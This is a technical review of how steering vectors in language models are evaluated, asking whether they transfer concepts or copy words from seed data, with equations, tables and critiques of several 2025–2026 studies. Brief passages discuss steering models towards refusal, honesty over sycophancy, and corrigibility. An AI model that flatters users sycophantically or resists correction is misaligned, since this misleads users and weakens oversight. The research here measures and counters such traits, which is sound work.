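Changing the seed data instead of the test shows which properties of that data a vector carries along. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson did this with seven simple relations between words, such as opposites, synonyms and plurals. They presented each relation in three formats: worked examples in English, worked examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

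One study compared two ways of building a vector. Both add up the outputs of a few attention heads, the units that make up a self-attention step, and differ only in how they choose the heads.

**Function vectors** use heads that cause the right answer. The researchers take a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?" and spoil it by replacing the inputs, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". They then run the model on the spoiled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measure

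effect = P(dirty | spoiled prompt, head replaced) − P(dirty | spoiled prompt)

The heads with the largest average effect go into the vector.

**Concept vectors** use attention heads that respond to the relation regardless of the prompt's format. To find these heads, the researchers measure how similar a head's outputs are for every pair of prompts, then use a rank correlation to check whether pairs about the same relation rank as more similar than pairs about different ones. A head scores highly if its output for "opposites" is similar in English, French and multiple choice.

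The two procedures chose different heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, they had no heads in common among their top 20 and six among their top 100. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Within one type of format, they had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors.

For the steering test, Opiełka and colleagues gave the model three examples of one relation, followed by two examples of translating English into French, and then a new word. The unsteered model tends to go on translating, and the vector should bring it back to the first relation. For the query "salty", the unsteered model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49%, and the opposite, "sweet", only 2%. Steering towards opposites raised these tokens most:

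| Seed prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French examples | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

A test that measured only the probability of "sweet" would find that the function vector fails with both French and multiple-choice seed data, but the two failures are different. "Su" and "dou" are evidently the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, both French for "sweet", so the vector from French data transferred both the relation and the language. The vector from multiple-choice data transferred only formatting, the bracket that comes before an answer letter.

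This is one query at the layer where each vector worked best. Opiełka and colleagues also chose the strength and the number of heads on prompts about opposites, so the other relations are a fairer test. To cover those, they compared the model's next-token probabilities when steering with matching and with non-matching seed data:

D = Σ p(token | non-matching vector) · log [p(token | non-matching vector) / p(token | matching vector)]

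D is 0 if both vectors have the same effect. D was lower for concept vectors in all four models tested, and their advantage was larger for multiple choice than for French.

In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish examples raised the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French examples did, so the foreign-language effect was not specific to French. The vectors seem to carry something like "answer in a foreign language", which is neither a seed word nor the concept. An overlap score against the Spanish seed prompts would not detect this at all.

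Another variation comes closer to ruling out word copying. The researchers put Spanish words and their Spanish opposites in the test prompt, and steered with a concept vector from English prompts. The right answer for *vivo* ("alive"), for example, is *muerto* ("dead"). Steering pushed the model towards Spanish opposites instead of English ones, which a vector that only promoted English words from its seed data couldn't do.

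Concept vectors, however, did almost nothing when the test prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they can strengthen a concept that is already there but not introduce one. Making a reply about drains mention a wedding requires introducing a concept. Function vectors can do this, and they also have larger effects when the formats match. The experiments cover only short answers to word puzzles, and it's unclear whether the split between the two kinds of head has an equivalent for topics and styles.

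### From clue lists to sentences

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, kept the intended word out of the seed data. Their vectors make a model write one word instead of a related one, for example "bank" instead of "treasury". Each contrast pair consists of two lists of clues from a guessing game, such as "money, finance, teller, account" and "money, finance, bonds, reserve". GPT-4o wrote 500 contrast pairs for each pair of words. Filters then removed lists that contained either word, a variant of it or a near-synonym, along with other faulty lists, which left about 130.

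They tested 15 intended words with three kinds of unfinished sentence:

- same context, which calls for the intended word: "She needed a place to deposit her paycheck and update her balance at the"
- related context, which calls for the word to be replaced: "The government moved public reserves to the"
- unrelated context, which calls for neither: "She booked a routine vaccine appointment at the local"

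Two scores measure the result. S is a rating by GPT-4o, which compares the steered text with the unsteered one and gives 0 for no shift towards the intended word, 1 for a partial shift and 2 for a clear shift in fluent text. The instructions tell it not to reward a mere mention of the word. The second score measures damage as the change in perplexity:

ΔPPL = PPL(steered text) − PPL(unsteered text)

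As a baseline, Wang and colleagues took the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word before any processing, and subtracted the embedding of "treasury" from that of "bank". They scaled the result to the length of the clue-list vector and added it at the same layer. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Context | Clue lists, S | Clue lists, ΔPPL | Embeddings, S | Embeddings, ΔPPL |
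|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| Related | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.71 |
| Unrelated | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

The baseline often produced the intended word in confused text. In one continuation, the government moved its reserves to the "bank of the river, away from the rising flood". In another, an ambulance took a man to the "hospital, where the clinic staff attended to him". A keyword count would score both as successes, although the first has the wrong kind of bank and the second mentions a clinic without replacing the hospital. With the clue-list vector, the printed continuations were "bank for safekeeping" and "clinic downtown".

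The related contexts are the real test of replacement. Their average of 0.66 means that at least a third of the continuations got 0, so steering failed fairly often. The higher figure for same contexts is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues kept only sentences that the unsteered model completed with the intended word in at least three of five attempts, so there was often nothing for steering to change.

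The test sentences also share a lot of vocabulary with the clue lists, even though their format is new. "Deposit" is a printed clue for "bank", and "appointment" and "outpatient" are clues for "clinic". All three appear in the printed sentences for those words. "Reserves", "bonds" and "fiscal" appear in both the clues and the sentences for "treasury".

More basically, the vector may capture just a preference for the word "bank" and not its meaning. Wang and colleagues record the activation at the end of the clue list, just before the model guesses. Every positive list leads to "bank" and every negative one to "treasury", so the confound that Yuan and Vlachos describe could arise here, even though neither word appears in the lists.

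The low score in unrelated contexts could also come from a fixed bonus for one word. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of "bank" by 20 in every context. If the word's probability was 20% after the sentence about public reserves and 0.001% after one about a violinist, it rises to 83% and 0.02%. The embedding baseline doesn't test this explanation, because it adds numbers meant for the model's input at a layer where the activations look quite different. Adding a constant to the score of "bank" at the output, as Yuan and Vlachos did for their labels, would test it directly.

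Further results are harder to explain by a single word. Wang and colleagues averaged the vectors for five replaced words. S was then 0.79 in contexts for those five words, 0.59 in contexts for related words they had set aside, and 0.23 in unrelated contexts. The intended word was the same in each case, so this tests the averaged vector in new contexts but doesn't test new ways of expressing the concept.

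In their experiment on behaviour, they built vectors from clue lists for words such as "refusal" and "comply", or "honest" and "sycophantic", and tested them on open questions. The average score for refusing harmful requests rose from 0.46 to 1.66, and the score for honest disagreement with a user's false claims rose from 0.39 to 1.54. A model doesn't decline a request by writing the word "refusal", so a bonus for that word can't explain the first result. On harmless prompts, the scores rose only to 0.28 and 0.30. Vectors built from multiple-choice questions about the same behaviours raised scores less on the intended prompts, to 1.36 and 1.24, and more on the harmless ones, to 0.58 and 0.62. A problem with answer labels could explain this, but the two kinds of seed data differ in so many ways that other explanations are just as plausible.

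### English seed data and prompts in other languages

SteerScope, the evaluation suite of Yang and colleagues, compares steering methods when the language of the prompt changes. The seed data are in English. The test uses 50 text concepts and 20 instructions per concept, with the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For each language, the researchers calculate how much steering raises the AxBench score above that of the unsteered model. Cross-lingual retention is

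R = (average gain in the four other languages) / (gain in English)

If the gain is 0.5 in English and averages 0.3 in the other languages, R is 0.6. Subtracting the unsteered model's score in the same language partly corrects for any general weakness in a language such as Korean. R is unstable when the English gain is tiny, so it is reported only when that gain is at least 0.1.

The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-2B. In each pair of numbers, the first is for English and the second is the average for the other languages. A loss is a fall in the judge's rating compared with no steering.

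| Method | Concept gain | Instruction loss | Fluency loss | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.92 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.35 / 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.46 |
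| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 | 0.43 |

A-PSR learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the steering strength for each token. It kept nearly all of its effect, as did fine-tuning with a small set of added weights (0.92).

The difference of means and FLAS have almost the same R for different reasons. With the difference of means, replies in the other languages expressed the concept just as strongly as replies in English, but were much less fluent and less relevant. With FLAS, they expressed the concept less strongly. Judging by R alone, both methods seem to depend on English to a similar degree, so the separate ratings are needed to tell them apart.

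Changing the prompt language doesn't prevent copying, because the reply can still contain English seed words. For example, a steered model asked in Korean how to unblock a drain might give ordinary Korean advice with "bride" and "lace" scattered through it in Latin letters. The judge may well credit the concept and mark down the fluency. That would produce the pattern in the table for HyperSteer and the difference of means, where the concept gain is unchanged and the loss of quality is much larger.

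The pattern could also arise without copying, because any disturbance of the activations may do more harm in languages that the model handles less well. None of SteerScope's 15 metrics measures overlap with the seed data, so the ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations. A first check would be easy for Chinese and Korean, since English words stand out by their alphabet. A few lines of code could count the words in Latin script and calculate what share of them occur in the seed data. Italian and Spanish need more care because they share many word roots with English, so it would be useful to look at the four languages separately.

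A reply without any English could still be limited to the seed texts' vocabulary. If the seed texts keep mentioning brides and lace, and a Korean reply mentions only the same things in Korean, the vector has transferred the meanings of individual words. That counts as concept transfer under the definition used here, but it is weaker than the transfer in a reply that brings up vows or speeches. An evaluator could also translate the seed vocabulary and count the translated words in the reply.

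High retention doesn't rule out copying either. Prompting has an R of 1.00, and a model with the steering instruction in its prompt can copy from it in any language.

**Changing the amount of seed data.** Yang and colleagues also measured how methods depend on the seed data themselves. Sample efficiency is the percentage of the full gain that a method reaches with fewer examples:

E(n) = 100 × (gain with n examples) / (gain with 144 examples)

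Here n, the total number of positive and negative examples per concept, is 6, 12, 36 or 72. On Gemma-2-9B, HyperSteer and the difference of means achieved a relatively large part of their full effect with a few examples, while A-PSR and FLAS needed more. But even with six examples per concept, HyperSteer's network is trained on far more text than a method that starts afresh for each concept.

A high E(n) doesn't reveal whether the vector took the concept or only a few words from those examples.

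**Changing which examples.** Sample sensitivity keeps the number of examples at 24 and varies the selection. The researchers draw five different sets for each concept, train on each, and compute the standard deviation of the five gains:

s = √[ Σ (gainᵢ − average gain)² / 4 ]

They then average s over 50 concepts. They have the model always pick its most probable token so that random variation in the generated text doesn't affect the result. A low value means the choice of examples hardly affects the size of the gain. They report it together with the average gain, because a method that never works also gets a low value.

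This design can miss copying because it compares only concept scores. If two vectors copy from different example sets, one vector's replies might mention lace and the other's cake, but both could get the same concept score, and the sensitivity would be zero. An evaluator could use the same five vectors to test for copying by checking whether each one's replies share more words with its own examples than with the other four sets. All five sets are about weddings, so vocabulary that any text on weddings would use raises the overlap with every set about equally. If replies consistently shared more words with their own vector's examples, that would point to lexical reproduction.

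## Separating words from meaning inside the vector

Tests with new words, concepts or languages measure how a steering vector changes what the model writes. A researcher who has the vector can also examine it directly. Each token has its own direction in activation space, so the researcher can measure how strongly the vector pushes towards "bride" or "lace" and subtract that push. If steering still works afterwards, it didn't depend on the direct push alone. These measurements are easy to misread, though, because a very small part of a vector can have a very large effect on the text.

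### How a vector raises the probability of one token

A model's output step multiplies the last layer's activation h by a fixed list of numbers uₜ for each token t, the token's unembedding direction. Leaving aside a rescaling that most models apply to h beforehand, this gives the token a score

zₜ = uₜ · h

and the model converts the scores into probabilities. Adding αv to the last layer's activation changes the score by

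Δzₜ = α (uₜ · v) = α |uₜ| |v| cos θ

where θ is the angle between v and uₜ. The token's odds against any token whose score stays the same are then e^Δzₜ times as high. To undo this, the researcher subtracts the part of v that lies along uₜ:

v′ = v − [(v · uₜ) / (uₜ · uₜ)] uₜ

Now v′ · uₜ = 0, so adding v′ at the last layer leaves the token's score unchanged. By Pythagoras, the length of the vector, or its norm, shrinks to

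|v′| = |v| √(1 − cos² θ)

With a cosine of 0.3, the square root is √0.91 = 0.954, so the vector loses only 4.6% of its norm. The table compares this loss with the effect on the token's odds, assuming for illustration that α|uₜ||v| = 20:

| Cosine with the token | Norm lost by removing it | Factor on the token's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 7 |
| 0.2 | 2.0% | 55 |
| 0.3 | 4.6% | 403 |
| 0.5 | 13.4% | 22,026 |

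At a cosine of 0.3, steering would raise a word's probability from 0.1% to about 29%. That is a large cosine for Gemma-2-9B, which has 3,584 activations per position. Two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a real vector of this kind. They trained steering vectors, one layer at a time, by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector was closest to the token "To", with a cosine of 0.37, so removing the component along that token would reduce the norm by about 7%. Putting "To" at the start of each answer, without steering, raised accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

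In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no token had a cosine above 0.12 with the vector, which corresponds to 0.7% of the norm. Starting each answer with "Step" still did better than the vector when the model always chose its most probable token, although the vector was fairly weak. These results make it hard to treat a component's share of the norm as its share of the effect, though starting an answer with a word isn't quite the same as leaving that word's component in the vector.

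### The analogy vector and the word "Imagine"

*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) used this kind of projection to repair a vector that makes models explain things by analogy. The seed data were 600 pairs of instructions, each containing a request for an analogy and a request for a literal or technical explanation of the same thing. The vector is the difference of means between the two kinds of request at the last token of the instruction.

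At a strength of 1, Gemma-2-9B-IT compared the way two computers open a connection to knocking on a door. At a strength of 2, its reply consisted almost entirely of "imagine". Xu found that the vector had a sizeable component along the unembedding direction of "Imagine" and removed it. These are the counts of the word at strength 2:

| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0–2 | 0–1 |
| Original vector | 37–40 | 4 |
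| Vector after removal | 3–6 | 1 |

Xu gives the reductions as 92% and 75%. The 92% figure is the best case, a drop from 37 to 3, while a drop from 40 to 6 would be 85%. The Llama result is a difference of three fewer occurrences of one word. At strengths from 0.5 to 1, the two vectors performed about equally well, so the repair matters mainly when steering is strong.

The removal reduced the norm by 1 to 5%, depending on the layer. For a single token, that loss corresponds to a cosine between 0.14 and 0.31, roughly 8 to 19 times the typical value for random directions. One would expect a loss this small from a vector with a strong component along one word, so Xu's conclusion that the direction is "predominantly semantic" doesn't follow.

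Xu also reports that "Imagine" makes up 10.27% of the vector's norm in Gemma and 7.68% in Llama, but doesn't define this share. If it refers to the squared norm, the cosines are 0.32 and 0.28, and removing "Imagine" should reduce the norm by 5.3% and 3.9%. This is close to the 3 to 5% that Xu gives for late layers. If the percentages are the cosines themselves, removing it should reduce the norm by only about half a percent or less.

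The rest of the vector contains every other systematic difference between the two kinds of instruction, including other words, so it can't be assumed to represent meaning. Xu lists smaller components along "think", "analogy", "like" and "similar". At strengths of 3 and above, the repaired vector sometimes made the model repeat "Okay" or "picture" instead.

**A loop doesn't prove that the vector has a word component.** *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that pushing SAE features to extreme values also often makes a model repeat one token indefinitely, so the strength of the intervention could cause some of the looping. Xu writes that quality recovered along with the word count. But in the main results, which all use the repaired vector, the Gemma models' scores collapse at strengths of 1.5 and above. A useful control would be to keep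 the original vector and block "Imagine" at the output. If the model then got stuck on another word, removing one token's direction would do little to fix the looping.

**Removing several words needs more care.** For a list of words, Xu's formula subtracts the projection onto each one separately. This is correct only if the words' directions are at right angles, and related words usually share a good deal. Suppose two tokens have unit-length directions with a cosine of 0.5, and v, also of length 1, has a cosine of 0.3 with each. Subtracting both projections leaves a dot product with each of them of

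0.3 − 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.5) = −0.15

The vector now pushes against both words. An evaluator could then mistake active suppression of a word for evidence that steering never needed it. To avoid this, the researcher should make the directions orthogonal first, or compute

v′ = v − U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀv

where the columns of U are the token directions and none is a combination of the others.

"Imagine" also doesn't appear to come from the seed data. The instructions that Xu prints ask for an analogy but don't contain the word. At the last token of an instruction, the model is already preparing the first word of its answer, and it often begins analogies with "Imagine". A vector can therefore have a strong word component even when the word isn't in the seed data, much as the vectors with a label-outcome confound captured the answer the model was about to give.

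The best evidence that this vector transfers a concept comes from the replies, and the norm adds nothing to that evidence. On 300 new topics, the repaired vector raised the judge's rating of analogy quality in Gemma-2-9B-IT from 2.74 to 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5. Human raters of a smaller sample also found more analogy in steered replies than in unsteered ones.

### How later layers restore a removed word

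Xu prints one reply from each of seven models steered with the repaired vector. Five of the replies contain "Imagine", and three begin with it. The other two begin with "Think of". When Xu instead prompted the same models for an analogy, five of the seven printed replies began with "Imagine". So the models still used the word about as often as they normally do in analogies, although the vector no longer pointed towards it.

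The projection only guarantees that the vector has no direct effect on the word at the output step. Xu added the vector at layer 18 of Gemma-2-9B-IT's 42 layers, so more than 20 layers could still turn "explain this by comparison" into "Imagine". Sinii and colleagues traced a short version of this process. Their vector for the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B also made "To" more likely as the first word. When they made the vector skip the last layer, it lost part of its benefit. When they made it skip only that layer's self-attention step, it kept more than half, so the feed-forward step evidently contributed much of the benefit.

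An evaluator who looks only at the tokens closest to a vector can miss a word in it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built vectors for 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or its plural, and tested them on six models. Even vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time had no coherent set of closest tokens. The vectors worked best when added at layers 2 to 8, while the right answer usually became readable from the model's activations only at layers 28 to 32.

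This is limited evidence about copying, because a vector for opposites has to produce "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big", so it could hardly work by promoting a single word. A vector that always promotes "bride" might be easier to read. Nadaf's results show that the method can miss how a working vector acts, but they don't show how often it would miss a copied word.

A more complete test would include the later layers. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change at the steering layer alters the last layer's activation. Then

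Δzₜ ≈ α (gₜ · v), with gₜ = Jᵀuₜ

The direction gₜ is the counterpart of uₜ at the layer where steering happens. J changes with the prompt, so the evaluator would have to average gₜ over many prompts, and the approximation gets worse as α grows. Removing gₜ could also keep the model from expressing the concept in legitimate ways, since a text about weddings normally needs some wedding words.

The same matrix gives another reason to distrust the norm. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that adding any component v₀ that the later layers discard leaves the output unchanged, to a first approximation, even though v₀ can make up most of the vector's norm. In their experiments on five traits, including politeness and sentiment, adding a random direction at right angles to v made a negligible difference on average.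 However, the random directions had length 1, so they would barely change a much longer steering vector.

### Looking for the concept among SAE features

A researcher can check whether the vector contains the intended concept instead of searching for unwanted words. SAE features are a natural reference because each has a text label. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla (2026) broke steering vectors down into SAE features and counted how often the feature matching the concept was among the top 20. The test covered 950 concepts from AxBench and a security collection called CryptoBench, with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT.

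The matching feature turned up at most 0.4% of the time, which would be about four concepts out of 950. If the SAE has around 16,000 features, picking 20 at random for each concept would find a match for about one concept. Shukla's statistical test didn't distinguish the results from chance at any layer or for any method. Vectors computed by formula seemed to align with SAE features, but mostly with those for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effect on the model's behaviour and were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts.

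The formatting result would be unsurprising if Shukla used AxBench's examples, because their positive and negative replies come from different models that format text differently. The abstract reports no measure of the words shared between the replies and the seed data, so the study doesn't establish that the replies copy the seed data's wording.

The low recovery rate could also mean that SAE features are a poor standard. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed how the usual decomposition goes wrong. An SAE computes its features as

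f = σ(Wv + b)

where W and b are learned numbers and σ sets negative values to zero. The SAE learned b for ordinary activations, which are much longer than steering vectors, so b can drown out Wv. Mayne and colleagues decomposed a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and then a vector consisting only of zeros. Four of the top five features were the same, and the strongest had a value of 95 for the real vector and 89 for the zeros.

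Scaling the vector up doesn't solve this, because subtracting one set of activations from another removes components that b offsets. The SAE also can't represent a push away from a feature, though these are probably common in steering vectors. Of the features active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the negative prompts. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting one decomposition from the other.

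These problems might explain a low recovery rate, depending on how Shukla decomposed the vectors. They don't affect a direct comparison of angles, so the near-right angles of the trained vectors need another explanation. One is that the SAE feature is itself a bad steering direction:

- Wu and colleagues found that SAE features did poorly in AxBench at both recognising and steering towards concepts, even though the benchmark took its concepts from their labels.
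- *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features which respond to a concept in the input often fail to produce it in the output, and that choosing features by their effect on the output improves steering two to three times.
- *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs and found only a weak rank correlation, of about 0.3, between how well people can interpret their features and how useful they are for steering.

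There is little reason to expect an effective vector to resemble a feature that only responds to the concept. The most informative control would be to run the same recovery test on vectors known to work through the matching feature. Without that control, a failure to recover the feature could be due to the SAE as easily as to the vector.

### Trained vectors that point away from the concept

Even a better reference direction might not separate words from meaning. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which a model learns a hidden fact from scattered examples in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to predict the outputs of a function with a meaningless six-letter name, then tested whether it could describe the function in words and code. In another, the model learned distances from "City 12345" to other cities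 and had to identify the real city.

The researchers trained a single steering vector directly and added it only where the codename appeared. On both tasks, it generalised at least as well as fine-tuning with a small set of added weights.

An obvious candidate for the city vector is the average activation for "London" over many sentences minus the average for "City 12345". Steering with this difference also worked at early layers. In the function task, however, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the corresponding differences, and were no closer to their own function's difference than to those of other functions. Training again from another random starting point produced yet another direction.

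The trained vectors therefore passed a behavioural test of transfer but failed a geometric one. The model could describe the rule from number pairs, which it can't have done simply by repeating outputs from its training data. An evaluator who took the low cosine as a sign of memorisation would have been wrong. However, these tasks test whether a model can identify a hidden fact, and a vector that makes a model write about weddings may behave differently.

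Two vectors can have a low cosine even when they work in the same way. Suppose they share a useful part of length 1, and each also has its own part of length 3 that later layers ignore, with all three parts at right angles to one another. Their dot product is 1 and each has a squared norm of 10, so their cosine is only 0.1. But different directions aren't always interchangeable. At each of two layers, Sinii and colleagues trained a new vector constrained to be at right angles to the original, and neither new vector matched the original's performance.

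The closest tokens gave mixed results here too. In a task where the model learned to prefer safe options, Wang, Engels and colleagues extracted a vector from the fine-tuned weights. Its ten closest tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". The words in Kannada and Russian suggest that the vector represents more than the English wording of its examples. On the other tasks, the closest tokens showed no recognisable pattern.

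### Checking a vector for copied text

Internal tests work best when they compare two specific explanations. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* examined a group of directions that could correct a model's wrong verdicts on arithmetic and seemed to represent whether a statement was true. On new examples, a simple classifier trained on these directions predicted the model's own answer perfectly but predicted the truth only at chance level. The directions represented what the model would answer, which a test for truth alone wouldn't have shown.

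The same approach would work for seed words. An evaluator could pair each content word in the seed data with an equally common word that fits the concept just as well but isn't in the data, for example "bride" with "groom" or "lace" with "satin". If the vector steers towards weddings in general, its components along the two groups should be similar. Consistently larger components along the seed words would point to a lexical bias. The evaluator could then remove the excess and see whether the concept score falls on new prompts. Removing every wedding word would be less informative, because it penalises the concept along with the copying.

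Such a test could detect a preference for individual words, but it would miss copied sentences. The vectors that made GPT-2 reproduce whole sentences must have relied on later layers to put the words in order, so their token components could look ordinary even when the model copies the seed texts word for word. To detect this copying, the evaluator has to compare the replies with those texts.

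## Judging concept expression and checking replies for copied text

Checking whether a steered reply expresses a concept in its own words requires both an LLM judge and a text comparison. The judge can recognise a concept, such as a wedding, in words the evaluator never thought of, which a text comparison cannot do. The comparison is needed to find sentences copied from the seed data, because the judge cannot identify them. Both methods have weaknesses that matter when copying is possible.

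### What different rubrics reward

Suppose someone asks a steered model how to unblock a drain, and the seed data contain the sentence about the bride, the white lace and the weeping father. Here are two invented replies.

*Stuffed:* Pour boiling water down the drain, then use a plunger, as steadily as a bride walks down the aisle in white lace. If the clog gives way, even her father will weep in the front row.

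*Fresh:* Pour boiling water down the drain, then use a plunger. Do it before Saturday if your sister is saying her vows in the garden, because eighty guests will want to use the sink.

Both replies are grammatical, answer the question and mention a wedding, but the first takes nearly all its wedding vocabulary from the seed sentence, while the second takes none. To guard against copying, a rubric should give the second reply a higher score.

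The most permissive rubric here comes from Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. Their judge gives a 1 if the text contains any word linked to the concept, "even if it does not make sense", and a 0 otherwise. They later wrote a stricter version for one concept, "evil", which requires evil to be the dominant meaning of the text. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues rate expression as absent, partial or clear. An evaluator could also give 1 for a mention and 2 for clear incorporation, or state that a reply may express the concept without using the words of its label. The table shows the concept ratings that each rubric's wording suggests, not ratings produced by a judge.

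| Rubric | Stuffed | Fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Any linked word is enough (0 or 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Concept must be the dominant meaning (0 or 1) | 0 | 0 |
| No, partial or clear expression (0 to 2) | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Mention or clear incorporation (0 to 2) | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Label words not required (0 to 2) | 2 | 2 |

None of these rubrics reliably scores the fresh reply above the stuffed one. Both replies fail the "dominant meaning" rubric because they are mainly about drains, so that rubric suits open-ended text better than answers to unrelated questions. Dropping the requirement for label words stops an overly literal judge from penalising fresh wording, but it doesn't lower the stuffed reply's score. The "mention or incorporation" rubric might give the stuffed reply a higher score because it spends more words on the wedding.

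Combining the concept rating with other ratings, as the AxBench score does, doesn't detect copying, because none of the three ratings depends on the seed data. If the evaluator replaced the seed texts with others on the same concept, a copied reply might no longer count as copied, but its score would stay the same. If the judge gives both drain replies a 2 on all three ratings, both get the maximum score of 2.

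Some concepts make the problem worse because they are defined partly by vocabulary, as with AxBench's word-based labels. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, steered towards 20 concepts, including "darkness-centric", whose definition specifies nocturnal vocabulary and gives "obsidian", "twilight" and "the abyss" as examples. They used each definition both to generate the prompts from which they built the vector and to write the judge's rubric, so the judge may reward words taken from the seed data. For such concepts, the evaluator should remove the example words from the rubric and check whether the reply uses other words that fit the definition.

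Their combined score is also more lenient than AxBench's. The judge rates concept and coherence from 0 to 100, and the score is the arithmetic mean of the two, so a perfectly coherent reply that ignores the concept gets 50 instead of the 0 it would get under AxBench. A fluent recitation that fits the question gets full marks under both scores.

### When "cold" and "sad" count as evil

Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked into a case where their judge was clearly wrong. They were measuring how the share of replies that express a concept changes with steering strength. At each strength, they sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether each reply expressed the concept. Their theory predicts an S-shaped curve, with the share rising smoothly from low at weak steering to high at strong steering.

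For a small Gemma model steered towards "evil", the curve rose, fell and then rose again. Reading the replies showed that the early rise came from texts with words such as "cold" or "sad", which the judge had labelled as evil. Most of this rise disappeared after the judge was given examples of related texts that shouldn't count, such as a string of words about sorrow, tears and roses.

The revised prompt makes the judge stricter about which words count as evil, but a reply can still pass on its words alone. One of the prompt's two positive examples is "blood guilt cruel punish hurt abuse revenge", and the prompt instructs the judge to accept repetitive wording. A steered model that kept repeating a few cruel words from its seed data would pass the strict test as easily as the permissive one.

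Taimeskhanov and colleagues say that the judge measures only the presence of the concept, and they measure the damage to the model separately. Their mathematical model defines a concept as a set of words, so a judge that looks for linked words suits that definition. But this means their curves can't be read as evidence of concept transfer. Gemma 3 12B also wrote the positive seed texts, each of which opens with a definition of the concept and goes on to first-person examples. Under strong steering towards "joy", the most likely next tokens included "joyful", "happiness" and "laughter", all words one would expect in such texts.

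They also tried four judges. Three models trained to follow instructions gave similar S-shaped curves, while a small base model without that training was unreliable. They plan to replace the yes-or-no labels with scores between 0 and 1, but they doubt this alone will solve the problem, since the same judge may still give weakly related words a substantial score.

### What agreement between judges can establish

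Robertson and colleagues made a much larger comparison, in which three models rated the same 88,000 replies. The replies covered 20 concepts, with 40 settings per concept. One setting was prompting, and the other 39 were combinations of steering layer and strength.

| Judge | Average concept score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.7 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 40.1 |

The three judges' scores for how strongly the same texts express their concepts differ by 19 points, but the judges agree well about which settings work better. The correlations between their average scores per setting range from 0.82 to 0.94. All three picked the same best steering setting for 9 of the 20 concepts, and each picked a different one for 4 concepts.

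Concept scores from papers with different judges aren't comparable, since changing the judge can affect scores more than changing the steering method. Rankings within one paper are more reliable. However, the high correlations between judges are for scores averaged over 100 or more replies, so they don't show that the judges agree about individual replies.

Agreement among judges also can't rule out a mistake they all share. If every judge gives full marks to a recited seed text, they will agree perfectly. An evaluator could check for shared mistakes by giving the judges replies whose origin is known, including recited seed texts, stuffed replies, fresh replies and texts with only loosely related words. Fifty of each would be enough to see whether a judge distinguishes them.

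A judge may also favor copied text if it wrote the seed texts, since language models may prefer text in their own style. In the experiments with "evil" and "joy", as in AxBench, the same model wrote the positive seed texts and judged the replies. Yang and colleagues avoid this overlap by using DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the seed texts and GPT-4o-mini to judge the replies.

### Human ratings in the analogy study

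Human raters can check the judge without relying on another language model. Xu recruited 15 people to rate explanations from the experiment in which a steering vector made models explain things by analogy. The 90 replies covered 30 topics under three conditions, and the raters didn't know which condition each reply came from. The model was asked for an analogy in the "prompted" condition and for a plain explanation in the "literal" condition. In the "steered" condition, it was asked for a plain explanation and steered with the analogy vector. The raters completed 1,318 of the 1,350 possible ratings.

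The human study used the judge's scale for analogy quality. A purely literal reply gets a 1, a brief comparison a 2, a shallow analogy a 3, and an analogy developed with several explicit correspondences a 5. The judge's column below averages its ratings for the three models in the human study, across all 300 topics.

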